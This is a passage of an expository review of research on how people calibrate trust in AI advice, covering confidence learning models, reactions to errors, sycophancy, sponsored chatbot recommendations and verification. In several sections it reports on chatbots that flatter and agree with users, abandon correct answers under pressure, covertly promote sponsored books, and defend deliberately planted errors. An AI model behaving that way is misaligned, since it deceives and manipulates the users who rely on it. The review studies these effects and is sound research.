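| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1 to 10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41 to 50 |
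|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence, and by the end they did as well as the standard group. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last 20 rounds correctly. With reversed confidence, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, where backwards labels removed most of the benefit of advice, experience would probably help some users, but nearly half might never work out the pattern.

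### A model of how users learn

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a short set of equations. They work in log-odds, a scale on which 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 10% is about −2.2:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The user turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into a personal belief that the answer is right, v:

logit(v) = b + w × logit(c)

Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers the user's belief in every answer, and w is the weight the user gives to stated confidence. A user with b = 0 and w = 1 takes stated confidence at face value, while a user with a negative w treats high confidence as a reason to doubt the answer.

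After each answer, the user learns whether it was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0) and adjusts both numbers in proportion to the surprise:

error = g − v

new b = b + a × error

new w = w + a × error × logit(c)

Here a is the learning rate, which determines how much one surprise changes the user's beliefs. Li and Steyvers estimate that people began with average values of 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w. A user with these values would think an answer had a 65% chance of being right if its stated confidence was 50%, and an 89% chance if it was 90%.

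Suppose the AI then gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence, and the learning rate is an illustrative 0.18. The error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. Baseline trust falls by 0.18 × 0.89, or 0.16, to 0.44. The weight on confidence falls by 0.16 × 2.2, or 0.35, to 0.34. When the AI next says 90%, the user's log-odds are 0.44 + 0.34 × 2.2, or about 1.18, so the user believes the answer is about 76% likely to be right. The table shows the results of this and other first experiences.

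| First answer the user sees | b afterwards | w afterwards | Belief in the next answer stated at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.60 | 0.69 | 89% |
| Wrong, stated at 90% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 76% |
| Wrong, stated at 50% | 0.48 | 0.69 | 88% |
| Wrong, stated at 10% | 0.55 | 0.80 | 91% |
| Right, stated at 90% | 0.62 | 0.73 | 90% |

A confident error lowers belief in the next confident answer by 13 points, while an error stated at 50% confidence lowers it by about one. An error stated at 10% confidence slightly raises belief in confident answers, because the AI's low confidence was justified. This pattern is much like the verdict on the two witnesses, and the equations produce it without invoking blame or broken promises.

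The equations also show why trust that starts high is easier to lose than to gain. A user who already gives an answer an 89% chance of being right is hardly surprised when it is, so one success raises that estimate by only about one percentage point. At this learning rate, it takes about five right answers stated with 90% confidence to make up for one wrong one. If the AI is right nine times out of ten when it states 90% confidence, the many small gains balance the rare large loss when the user's belief is at 90%, which matches the AI's accuracy.

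Real learners followed a less regular pattern than this example. For each person, Li and Steyvers estimated separate learning rates for b and w after right and wrong answers, four in all. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers (a rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed faster after right answers (0.51 compared with 0.14). People seem to have learned most from the outcomes that revealed the AI's bias. When the overconfident AI stated 50% confidence, people's belief in its answer had fallen from about 65% to 13% by the last round. For the underconfident AI, it had risen from about 64% to 92%. The full model correctly predicted 75% of individual judgements.

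In the group with reversed confidence, participants who learned the pattern ended with an average w of −2.15. The non-learners ended at 0.01, so they had stopped using the confidence numbers but had not started reading them in reverse. Their w adjusted far more slowly than the learners', especially after wrong answers (a rate of 0.015 compared with 0.50).

### From dots to chatbot answers

These results are encouraging, but the task was unusually easy to learn from. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones by a d′ of 4, and a perfect learner could have reached 97% accuracy. In the language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, internal confidence separated them much less well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, or a d′ of about 1. The scores for right and wrong answers overlap much more at that level, so a user would need to see many more answers to notice any pattern.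 Participants also learned the truth within seconds of each of their 50 judgements.

Chatbots rarely give a numerical confidence. If every answer sounds equally assured, c is constant in the equations. Errors can then lower the user's trust in all the answers, but the user can't learn from them which answers to trust more unless some other cue, such as the topic of the question, varies with accuracy.

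### Errors in one topic and trust in another

A user who catches a chatbot getting a date wrong might sensibly doubt its other dates but still trust it to correct grammar. There is some evidence that people make such distinctions. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that when a system's confidence was misplaced for one type of question, people lost trust in it for that type.

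Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people's experience with an AI on one task affects what they expect of it on another. They had 240 people work through three tasks with the same simulated AI, in varying order, with ten rounds per task. The AI was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. After every round, participants saw the correct answer and then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

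People who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Some people may give high numbers to everything, which would produce a similar link, though the analysis allowed for differences between individuals.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as a departure from rational belief because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since all three tasks involved the same system, and someone who has just watched it fail at grammar has some reason to question its travel plans. The carry-over is harmful only if it is larger than the real connection between a system's abilities. The researchers chose the accuracies in their experiment, so it can't show how large that connection is for actual chatbots.

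Within each task, people also learned too slowly. Biswas and colleagues asked participants beforehand how a right or wrong answer would change their estimate, and used the replies to work out how many past answers their first impression was worth. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the right size for each step:

step = (outcome − current belief) / (weight of first impression + answers seen so far)

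Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 80% of the time and gives that expectation as much weight as four observed answers. After one wrong answer, their estimate should fall by 0.80 / 5, or 16 points, to 64%. Participants moved only about half as far as the rule prescribes, which in this example would leave them at about 72%. The benchmark came from their own predictions, so they reacted less to real errors than they had expected to.

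### How much an error costs, and for how long

Other recent experiments also find that reactions to errors are small. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

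If the tool had kept performing as it did in the demonstration, those chances would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. The value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only six cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain why they bid low in general but doesn't obviously explain why the number of failures affected their bids so little.

Anthis and colleagues had also expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things is harder to predict. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This matters for language models because they can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. Their mistakes on easy tasks may not deter users much more than their mistakes on hard ones.

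Errors that users only suspect seem to reduce their trust even less. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases in which an AI contradicted something a participant was at least 90% sure of and the participant hardly changed their mind. In the next round, participants moved toward the AI's recommendation by only 0.7 percentage points less than usual, after adjustment for differences between people and rounds. Similarly, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues that gave no feedback, people rejected false arguments but did not trust the model less because of them.

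Errors that people know about can have longer effects. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* found that as few as five answers with misjudged confidence, especially confident wrong answers, lowered trust over many later interactions and made people work less effectively with the system. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that feedback generally raised trust in an accurate system over time. But after rounds in which relying on the system had backfired, people trusted it less in the next round and did worse as a result. Both papers predate today's chatbots, and their systems gave predictions or short answers, with no conversation that might have regained the user's trust.

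Outside experiments, many people say that hallucinations have not changed their trust, including 49% of participants in the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Another 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Some of those who lost trust had not known about hallucinations until they saw one in the survey. Others lost trust but kept their habits. One wrote that the experience "made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less."

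Unchanged trust may be reasonable for someone who already expected occasional errors. It may also mean the errors did too little harm to matter, or the user quickly forgot them. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, coded people's comments on different kinds of mistake. After a hallucination, about 20% of the comments made future trust conditional on the AI's later performance, 18% expressed a loss of trust, and 20% accepted that AI makes mistakes. People who make their trust conditional need to know whether later answers are right, and for most questions they would have to check themselves.

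## Judging an adviser's motives

An adviser with a perfect record can still mislead when they have something to gain. A car dealer may answer general questions about engines honestly but be vague about the rust on a car he wants to sell. Sperber and colleagues consider honesty a bigger concern than competence when people communicate, because their interests rarely match exactly, so listeners need some idea of what a speaker wants.

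Knowing an adviser's motive lets you predict which way the advice will lean. A car dealer's praise for her most expensive car is weak evidence that it's good, but if she tells you to buy the cheap one, you can probably believe her.

People with interests of their own influence what a language model writes, even though the model itself earns no commission. Training that rewards answers people approve of can teach the model to please them. A company that builds a shopping assistant on a model can add instructions to favour certain products. Users normally see the reply but not the training or instructions behind it.

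### Mistaken or instructed to mislead

In their experiments, Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for, so its wrong answers were deliberate. After Experiment 1, participants rated, from 1 to 7, two explanations for anything incorrect the adviser had said. One was that it had made errors, and the other was that somebody had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | "Mistaken" | "Instructed to mislead" |
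|---|---|---|
| All right | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Half right | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| All wrong | 5.7 | 5.9 |

People who had just learned that the model was wrong four times in a row found ignorance and malice both likely explanations and hardly preferred either. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling the two apart. The ratings fit that conclusion, but a forced choice would have tested it better, because a participant could believe both explanations. Participants also had little evidence to judge from, since an adviser who guesses will get four two-option questions wrong one time in 16. But the consent form had warned them that the study involved some deception, which should have made them more likely to suspect it.

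A user who mistakes deliberate steering for ignorance may keep trusting the model on subjects where it is competent, where it can mislead most effectively.

In Experiment 3, people who never learned the correct answers still rated the always-wrong model as more deceptive than the always-right one after talking to it. However, they followed it just as often.

### Flattery and persuasion

Jones and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with successful persuasion. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of conversations by hand, and GPT-5.5 then labelled all 3,563. Among people who had disagreed with the model, flattery had the strongest association. The odds of persuasion were 1.55 times as high in conversations with flattery as in those without it, or 1.83 times as high after adjusting for other tactics in the same conversation.

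Because a model might flatter people who are already being persuaded, the researchers looked only at its first message and adjusted for what the participant had written before it. Flattery in that message was associated with 2.49 times the odds of persuasion, which is equivalent to raising a 60% chance to 79%. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so people who attract compliments may be easier to persuade. Flattery also can't be essential, because GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

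### Agreement from a system that adapts to the user

Flattery is one form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise the user regardless of merit. Sycophantic agreement is harder to recognize than flattery because agreement from an independent adviser is good evidence that the user is right.

Take the earlier example of a user who is right 70% of the time and an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time. They agree on 62% of two-option questions and are both right on 56%, so a shared answer has a 56/62, or 90%, chance of being right. Now suppose the adviser repeats the user's view on a share s of the questions and answers independently on the rest:

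P(right, given agreement) = [0.70s + 0.56(1 − s)] / [s + 0.62(1 − s)]

| Share of questions on which the adviser repeats the user's view | How often they agree | User right when they agree | User right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 90% | 37% |
| 50% | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| 100% | 100% | 70% | never disagree |

A fully sycophantic adviser leaves the user where they started, at 70%, though the user now feels confirmed. Its disagreement is still fully informative, because it only disagrees when it isn't copying the user. A user who suspects a chatbot of trying to please should therefore discount its agreement but take its objections seriously, like the dealer's recommendation of the cheap car. The user can also avoid giving the chatbot an answer to copy by asking "When did the Suez Canal open?" instead of "It was 1859, wasn't it?"

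Ordinary models fall somewhere in the middle of the table. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language technology, each presented with a user's view. Without special instructions, its answers matched the user's view 72% to 80% of the time, whereas a neutral model would average 50%. A model would produce those figures if it copied the user's view on 43% to 60% of the questions and ignored it on the others.

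### Whether sycophancy raises trust

An early test suggested that people are not fooled by a chatbot's flattery. In *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024), 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version built to agree with whatever they said. They had to consult it on the first question and could ignore it on the other two. Of those using standard ChatGPT, 94% consulted it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 58% of those using the agreeable version.

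Even 58% probably overstates people's trust, because anyone who consulted the agreeable version and kept their own answer counted as following it. Sixteen people used it throughout without learning the correct answers, and 15 of them said its responses were not reliable or accurate. But Carro acknowledges that the sycophancy was greatly exaggerated. The study also excluded 70 other participants, some because the agreeable version had malfunctioned and given accurate answers.

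People can recognise heavy sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated very sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference. Milder forms are harder to recognise, and most of the novices in Bo's experiment missed the flattery.

Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied a model's praise and agreement independently in an experiment with 224 people. Shifting the model's stance towards the user's lowered trust when the model was complimentary but raised it when its tone was neutral. People seem to wonder why a complimentary model agrees with them, but to take agreement in a neutral tone as an independent opinion.

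The largest of these studies found that sycophancy raises trust. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either took their side or didn't. When the model took their side, people rated its competence about 8% higher and its integrity about 9% higher, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also more certain that they had been right, by one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

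The comparison may exaggerate the appeal of sycophancy because, according to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told the other model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results may reflect people's dislike of being condemned more than their liking for support.

Naveed and Fain compared an ordinary model with more and less sycophantic versions of it. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version scored 4.26 out of 5 for trust. Instructions to put accuracy first and hold its ground lowered the score to 3.73. The two versions instructed to be more agreeable did not differ significantly from the ordinary one, perhaps because it was already so agreeable.

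When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer to factual questions, the accuracy-first version finished with 82% right, the ordinary one with 60%, and the most agreeable one with 9%. The study shows that a model that gives up correct answers under pressure can make just as good an impression. It doesn't show that people would trust a model after seeing it do this, because participants discussed opinions with the model and never saw it happen. The instructions also changed the model's warmth, so some participants may have marked down the accuracy-first version for being blunt.

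Participants gave lower ratings to a system that was willing to contradict them, whereas people who judged motives well would give it extra credit. The objections still had some effect. Participants lost confidence in their opinion in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% of those with the ordinary one, although the overall test across the four versions fell just short of significance.

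People can prefer agreeable chatbots without misjudging their accuracy. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, so some of them evidently wanted company more than advice. However, Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", and the earlier version of their paper reports that they did so about as often as participants who talked to the disapproving model.

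### Sponsored recommendations

A salesperson's motive is the one people know best, and it may soon be common in chatbots. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether shoppers notice it. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

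Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the average percentage of the books each participant named that were sponsored, with participants who noticed no bias scored as zero.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
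| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and 14.6% did when it had instructions to hide its intent. Those who noticed usually named the right books (80% and 68%, respectively), so people had more trouble suspecting a motive than working out what it was.

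The chatbots praised the sponsored books, as any salesperson would, but they also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Shoppers may have been watching for enthusiasm, and so could easily have missed a lukewarm sentence about a rival book. They were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot ran down the alternatives more, but this is only a correlation because the experiment didn't control which tactics the models used.

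Disclosure did not clearly help. Sponsored choices were 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant, though the margin of error allows for a benefit of up to about 12 points. The comparison was also not fully randomised, because the researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. The 35.1% figure is also hard to interpret, because people who see a "Sponsored" label may not think of it as bias.

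Participants had little reason to resist the sponsored books. The chatbot's search tool picked books that matched their request before the researchers marked any as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average as suitable as the rest. A shopper whose chatbot promotes an overpriced insurance policy has more to lose and might pay more attention to a "sponsored" label.

### The imagined speaker

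Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, offers an explanation for why people's checks on a speaker fail with AI. When people can't judge a claim themselves, they judge who made it. With a person, they can ask what the speaker stands to gain, what reputation is at risk and where the claim came from. A chatbot's reply gives them almost none of this information. But people apply social judgements to machines without thinking, so they imagine a speaker based on the reply's tone, fluency and confidence, and fill in the rest from their idea of an expert.

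The reader then assesses somebody's honesty and expertise in the usual way, but that person doesn't exist. The reader has imagined them from the answer's tone and confidence, which training for approval has shaped. In Kubsch's words, the check "runs faithfully on a fabricated referent". This can lead readers to trust an answer too much or too little. A reader who thinks of science as settled and technical may imagine an authority and defer to it. A reader whose community has been harmed by scientists may reject a correct answer because of the same technical tone.

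Kubsch's argument is theoretical, with no new data. Sun's results fit it, since tone changed how people interpreted the same agreement. It also fits the finding that participants considered a model "objective" even though it had been instructed to take their side.

Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues fits less well with the idea that readers' picture of the speaker decides what they accept. They gave 801 people identical replies about an imagined conflict, labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. The AI label lowered trust, but the sycophantic replies swayed people just as much, although the label should have changed that effect if the idea were right. People who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more, as Kubsch would expect. But the researchers measured that impression instead of assigning it, so being told they were right may have made people see the adviser as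 objective. The imagined speaker may therefore matter more for how people rate a chatbot than for whether they believe it.

### Judging the company and the product

One reply to Kubsch is that users can judge a chatbot as a product, without having to imagine anybody. People judge products all the time by who makes them, how they have performed and how the maker earns its money. These are real things that a user can find out about.

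The evidence is strongest for judgments of performance, since people adjust their trust to a model's record when they learn the correct answers. They can also distinguish between versions of a product. In Carro's experiment, 38% of the people with the agreeable version said they would go on using language models under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT. They blamed the special version or its instructions. But they had seen the most blatant form of sycophancy. A model that is only somewhat too agreeable makes no obvious errors for users to count, and many may not trust the product less because of it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 1.3% of the user discussions it analysed described a loss of trust because of ChatGPT's sycophancy, while some users welcomed the validation.

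The results on incentives are more discouraging. Salvi and colleagues labeled the sponsored recommendations, but most shoppers who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book. A fuller explanation had some effect. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept the book. When the researchers then revealed the whole design, including which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels throughout, so they must have learned something new, perhaps that the chatbot had been arguing for those books and not merely listing them.

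The incentive to please users can exist without a sponsor or a secret instruction. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy while it attracts users. Anyone can know in advance that this incentive favors answers that confirm what the user has just said.

None of this tests the part of the reply that concerns the developer. Researchers could tell some people which company built a chatbot and how it makes money, and see whether they become warier only of answers related to that business. If they became warier of everything, they would discount good advice on subjects in which the company has no stake.

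## Deciding whether to check

A user who can't judge an answer from its wording, the chatbot's record or its maker's interests can still look it up. Looking things up takes time, and nobody does it for every answer, so users have to decide which answers are worth checking.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making if:

chance of error × loss avoided × chance of catching the error > effort of checking

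Suppose a student is about to write that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, a date she got from a chatbot. Looking it up takes two minutes and would expose a mistake nine times out of ten. A wrong date would lose her marks that she values at 30 minutes of work. If the chatbot gets 20% of such dates wrong, a check saves her 0.20 × 30 × 0.9, or 5.4 minutes on average, which is more than the two minutes it takes. If it gets 2% wrong, a check saves about half a minute, so she should skip it. At that error rate, checking would be worthwhile only if she valued the lost marks at nearly two hours of work.

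The table shows what happens over 100 dates.

| | 20% of dates wrong | 2% of dates wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost if she checks every date | 260 minutes | 206 minutes |
| Total cost if she checks none | 600 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Wrong dates left if she checks every date | 2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong dates left if she checks none | 20 | 2 |

A student who follows the rule checks everything from the worse chatbot and nothing from the better one. The better chatbot saves her more than three hours, but she hands in two wrong dates with either one.

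Errors also become harder to catch as models improve. She would find a mistake in about one check in six with the worse chatbot but only about one in 56 with the better one, and most people would give up long before making 56 checks. The remaining errors may also be subtler, since developers can fix obvious ones more easily. If her chance of catching an error fell from 90% to 50%, checking would be worthwhile only if she stood to lose at least 200 minutes from a mistake.

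She can do better if she has some idea which answers are doubtful. Suppose five of the better chatbot's 100 dates look odd to her, and one of those five is wrong. The error rate among the odd dates is 20%, so she should check those five and leave the other 95 alone. This works only as long as wrong answers look different from right ones.

Some evidence suggests that people weigh effort this way. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

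### What people say they do

In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of respondents said they always verified what a language model told them, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. A quarter said they based the decision on how serious a mistake would be. One respondent used a rule close to the formula above, checking more when a wrong answer would have a greater impact, when they knew too little to judge the answer themselves, and when it seemed illogical.

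Relying on the last of these conditions alone is risky. Another respondent, who verified answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", would never check a false date that seemed plausible.

The 38% figure is probably too high. Some respondents who said they always verified answers also admitted relying uncritically on the model's summaries. The respondents, mostly from Germany and Switzerland, answered the survey online, and nobody observed what they did. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited in the survey paper, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. People also rarely clicked on the sources in Google's AI summaries, though they could have checked in other ways.

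### Questions in real conversations

Chat logs show what users type after reading an answer. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted these replies into "checking" (asking for evidence or confirmation), "challenging" (disputing the answer or offering a different one) and "accepting" (carrying on without doing either).

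Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers, which is more than the click data would suggest, but this scrutiny was unevenly spread. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. This group included 14% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5% of those that began with a writing task, perhaps because code that doesn't run exposes an error immediately.

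The answers gave users little to check, often using phrases such as "according to official reports" without a link. The chatbot invoked some authority, such as "research" or "experts", in 31.9% of answers but gave a web address in only 1.33%. Both figures are rough. A person reviewed a small sample of the appeals to authority and found that only about two-thirds were genuine, which would lower the first figure to around 21%. The second is probably too low, because the saved records from ChatGPT and Gemini had no separate field for sources that users may have seen on screen.

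Uncertain wording in an answer was only slightly associated with what users did next. When an answer included it, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high as when it didn't, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. These figures were further apart in technical conversations, at 1.08 and 0.86. Users there seem to have responded to hedges more by asking questions than by objecting, though other features of the hedged answers could explain this.

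These small differences don't contradict the medical experiment in which people searched the web more often after a first-person hedge, because the logs contain only what users typed to the chatbot. A user who checks an answer elsewhere and then continues the chat without questioning it counts as accepting it. Someone who reads an answer and closes the window isn't in the data, so the share of all answers that people question in the chat may be well below 28.7%.

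The logs also don't record who was right. A user who replies "No, it opened in 1859" counts as challenging the answer, whether the answer was correct or not. Biswas and Lin therefore measured how often people questioned answers, but not whether they questioned the ones that were wrong.

### Asking the same chatbot

Typing "Are you sure?" takes a user almost no effort, but it may be very unlikely to catch an error because the user is asking the same system that made the claim.

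In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. Participants worked with a GPT-4 chatbot that had hidden instructions to include particular errors and defend them if questioned. They could also use a search engine. The researchers recorded every click, scroll and keystroke, and looked for patterns associated with more of the planted errors in people's final work.

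Some participants paused for a long time during the ranking task, typed and deleted text in the chat window, and then adopted the chatbot's ranking anyway. They apparently felt some doubt, but settled it by consulting the same chatbot that had made the error. This pattern comes from a group of only nine people.

The other patterns come from groups of 13 to 34 people. Participants who relied less on the false answers tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, they read its answer once and then worked through the list on their own, while those who relied heavily on the false answers went back to the chatbot's answer for each item. When planning the trip, those who relied heavily copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while the others did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result.

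Liu and colleagues hope that software could detect such signs and intervene only when a user needs help. The copying result supports this less than it seems to, because they scored the trip task by counting planted errors in the final itinerary. Anyone who pasted more of the chatbot's text would tend to score worse, whatever they thought of it. A person could also copy a lot of text because they had already checked it. Useful software would have to distinguish these cases, and the researchers have not yet tested any on new users.

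### What a search achieves

Checking an independent source works better, at least when people do it. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 Americans rate the accuracy of nine chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Some answers were true, and others contained either a subtle fabrication (a "minor" hallucination) or an obvious one (a "major" one). One group saw only the answers, a second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of the results.

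| Average accuracy rating | Answers only | Search results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Gap between true answers and minor hallucinations | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Both kinds of search roughly doubled the gap in trust between true answers and subtly false ones. People got better at telling the two apart, because they trusted false answers less without trusting true ones less. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, so participants usually had one to compare with the chatbot's.

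Only people who searched for themselves gave true answers higher ratings. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when a system supplies evidence for its own answer. That would fit what people know about self-interested speakers. But the difference between the two search groups was barely significant, and the researchers say it needs replication.

After a search, people still gave subtly false answers a rating of 3.4, above the middle of the scale. This may be partly because most of the text in those answers was true, which would make the rating less of a failure than it looks. People who searched for themselves were also more confident in their ratings than those who saw only the answers.

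People in the search groups were either shown the results or had to search for them using a query already typed in. The experiment therefore measures how likely a check is to catch an error, but it doesn't measure how many people would choose to check. Developers may be reluctant to encourage checking, since both search groups rated the chatbot lower overall (about 3.3, compared with 3.55 for people who saw only the answers).

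### Warnings

The easiest way to encourage checking is a general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review the evidence and find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions they cover. They also note that almost every experiment measures whether people relied on an answer, while few measure whether people doubted it or tried to check it.

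Like the randomly placed hedges in the medical experiment, a warning on every answer can improve discrimination only by prompting people to look harder.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found that a warning beside every answer slightly lowered people's accuracy ratings of false answers without significantly changing those of true ones. The experiment showed 419 people 18 answers from the older model GPT-3.5, a third of them true. In one set of answers, something white became a "pale violet hue" in the subtly false version and neon green in the blatantly false one. The researchers had asked everyone to judge accuracy, so participants were already paying more attention to it than most chatbot users do.

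A warning made no difference to how often medical students followed ChatGPT's advice in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026). The 186 students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases and then saw ChatGPT argue for the other one. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without it. But the researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous, so neither diagnosis was clearly right. The students also followed the advice so rarely without the warning that it could hardly have lowered their trust much further.

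Bo and colleagues tested several interventions in one experiment, so the results can be compared directly. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the law school questions when it differed from their own. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Switched when the advice was right | Switched when the advice was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
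| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

Much like highlighting, implying the answer led people to use less bad advice, but it seems to have led them to use less good advice too. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between the two (p = 0.04), and that result is weak evidence because the researchers made many such comparisons.

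The implied answers were meant to make people think. On the law school questions, the model argued for an option without naming it. On the bean-counting task, it left out the last step of the calculation. People then moved towards good estimates 67% of the time, down from 91%, and towards bad ones 57% of the time, down from 85%. They spent much longer on the advice and used less of it, but were no better at choosing when to use it, with d′ still at about 0.3.

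### Warnings about particular errors

A more specific warning can direct a reader to the part of an answer that needs checking. Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach more promising, though the evidence is limited. They cite work in which people caught more errors across three kinds of task after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. Kim and colleagues suggest software that highlights contradictions in an answer.

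*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) tested warnings written specifically for each chatbot answer in a history quiz. When the chatbot's answer was subtly false, people who saw these warnings got 89% of the questions right, compared with 81% for people who saw a standard warning and 64% for people who saw none. All three groups got at least 97% right when the chatbot's answer was true. But only 18 people took part across the three groups, so two or three unusually careful participants could have produced much of the difference. Every group also did worse on the errors meant to be obvious than on the subtle ones, which suggests that the questions differed in difficulty.

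One participant asked why the system couldn't give the right answer if it had enough information to write the warning, and often it could. A specific warning is most useful when software can detect that a claim is doubtful but can't determine what is true, and the researchers would need to test the warnings on such cases.

### Making people think first

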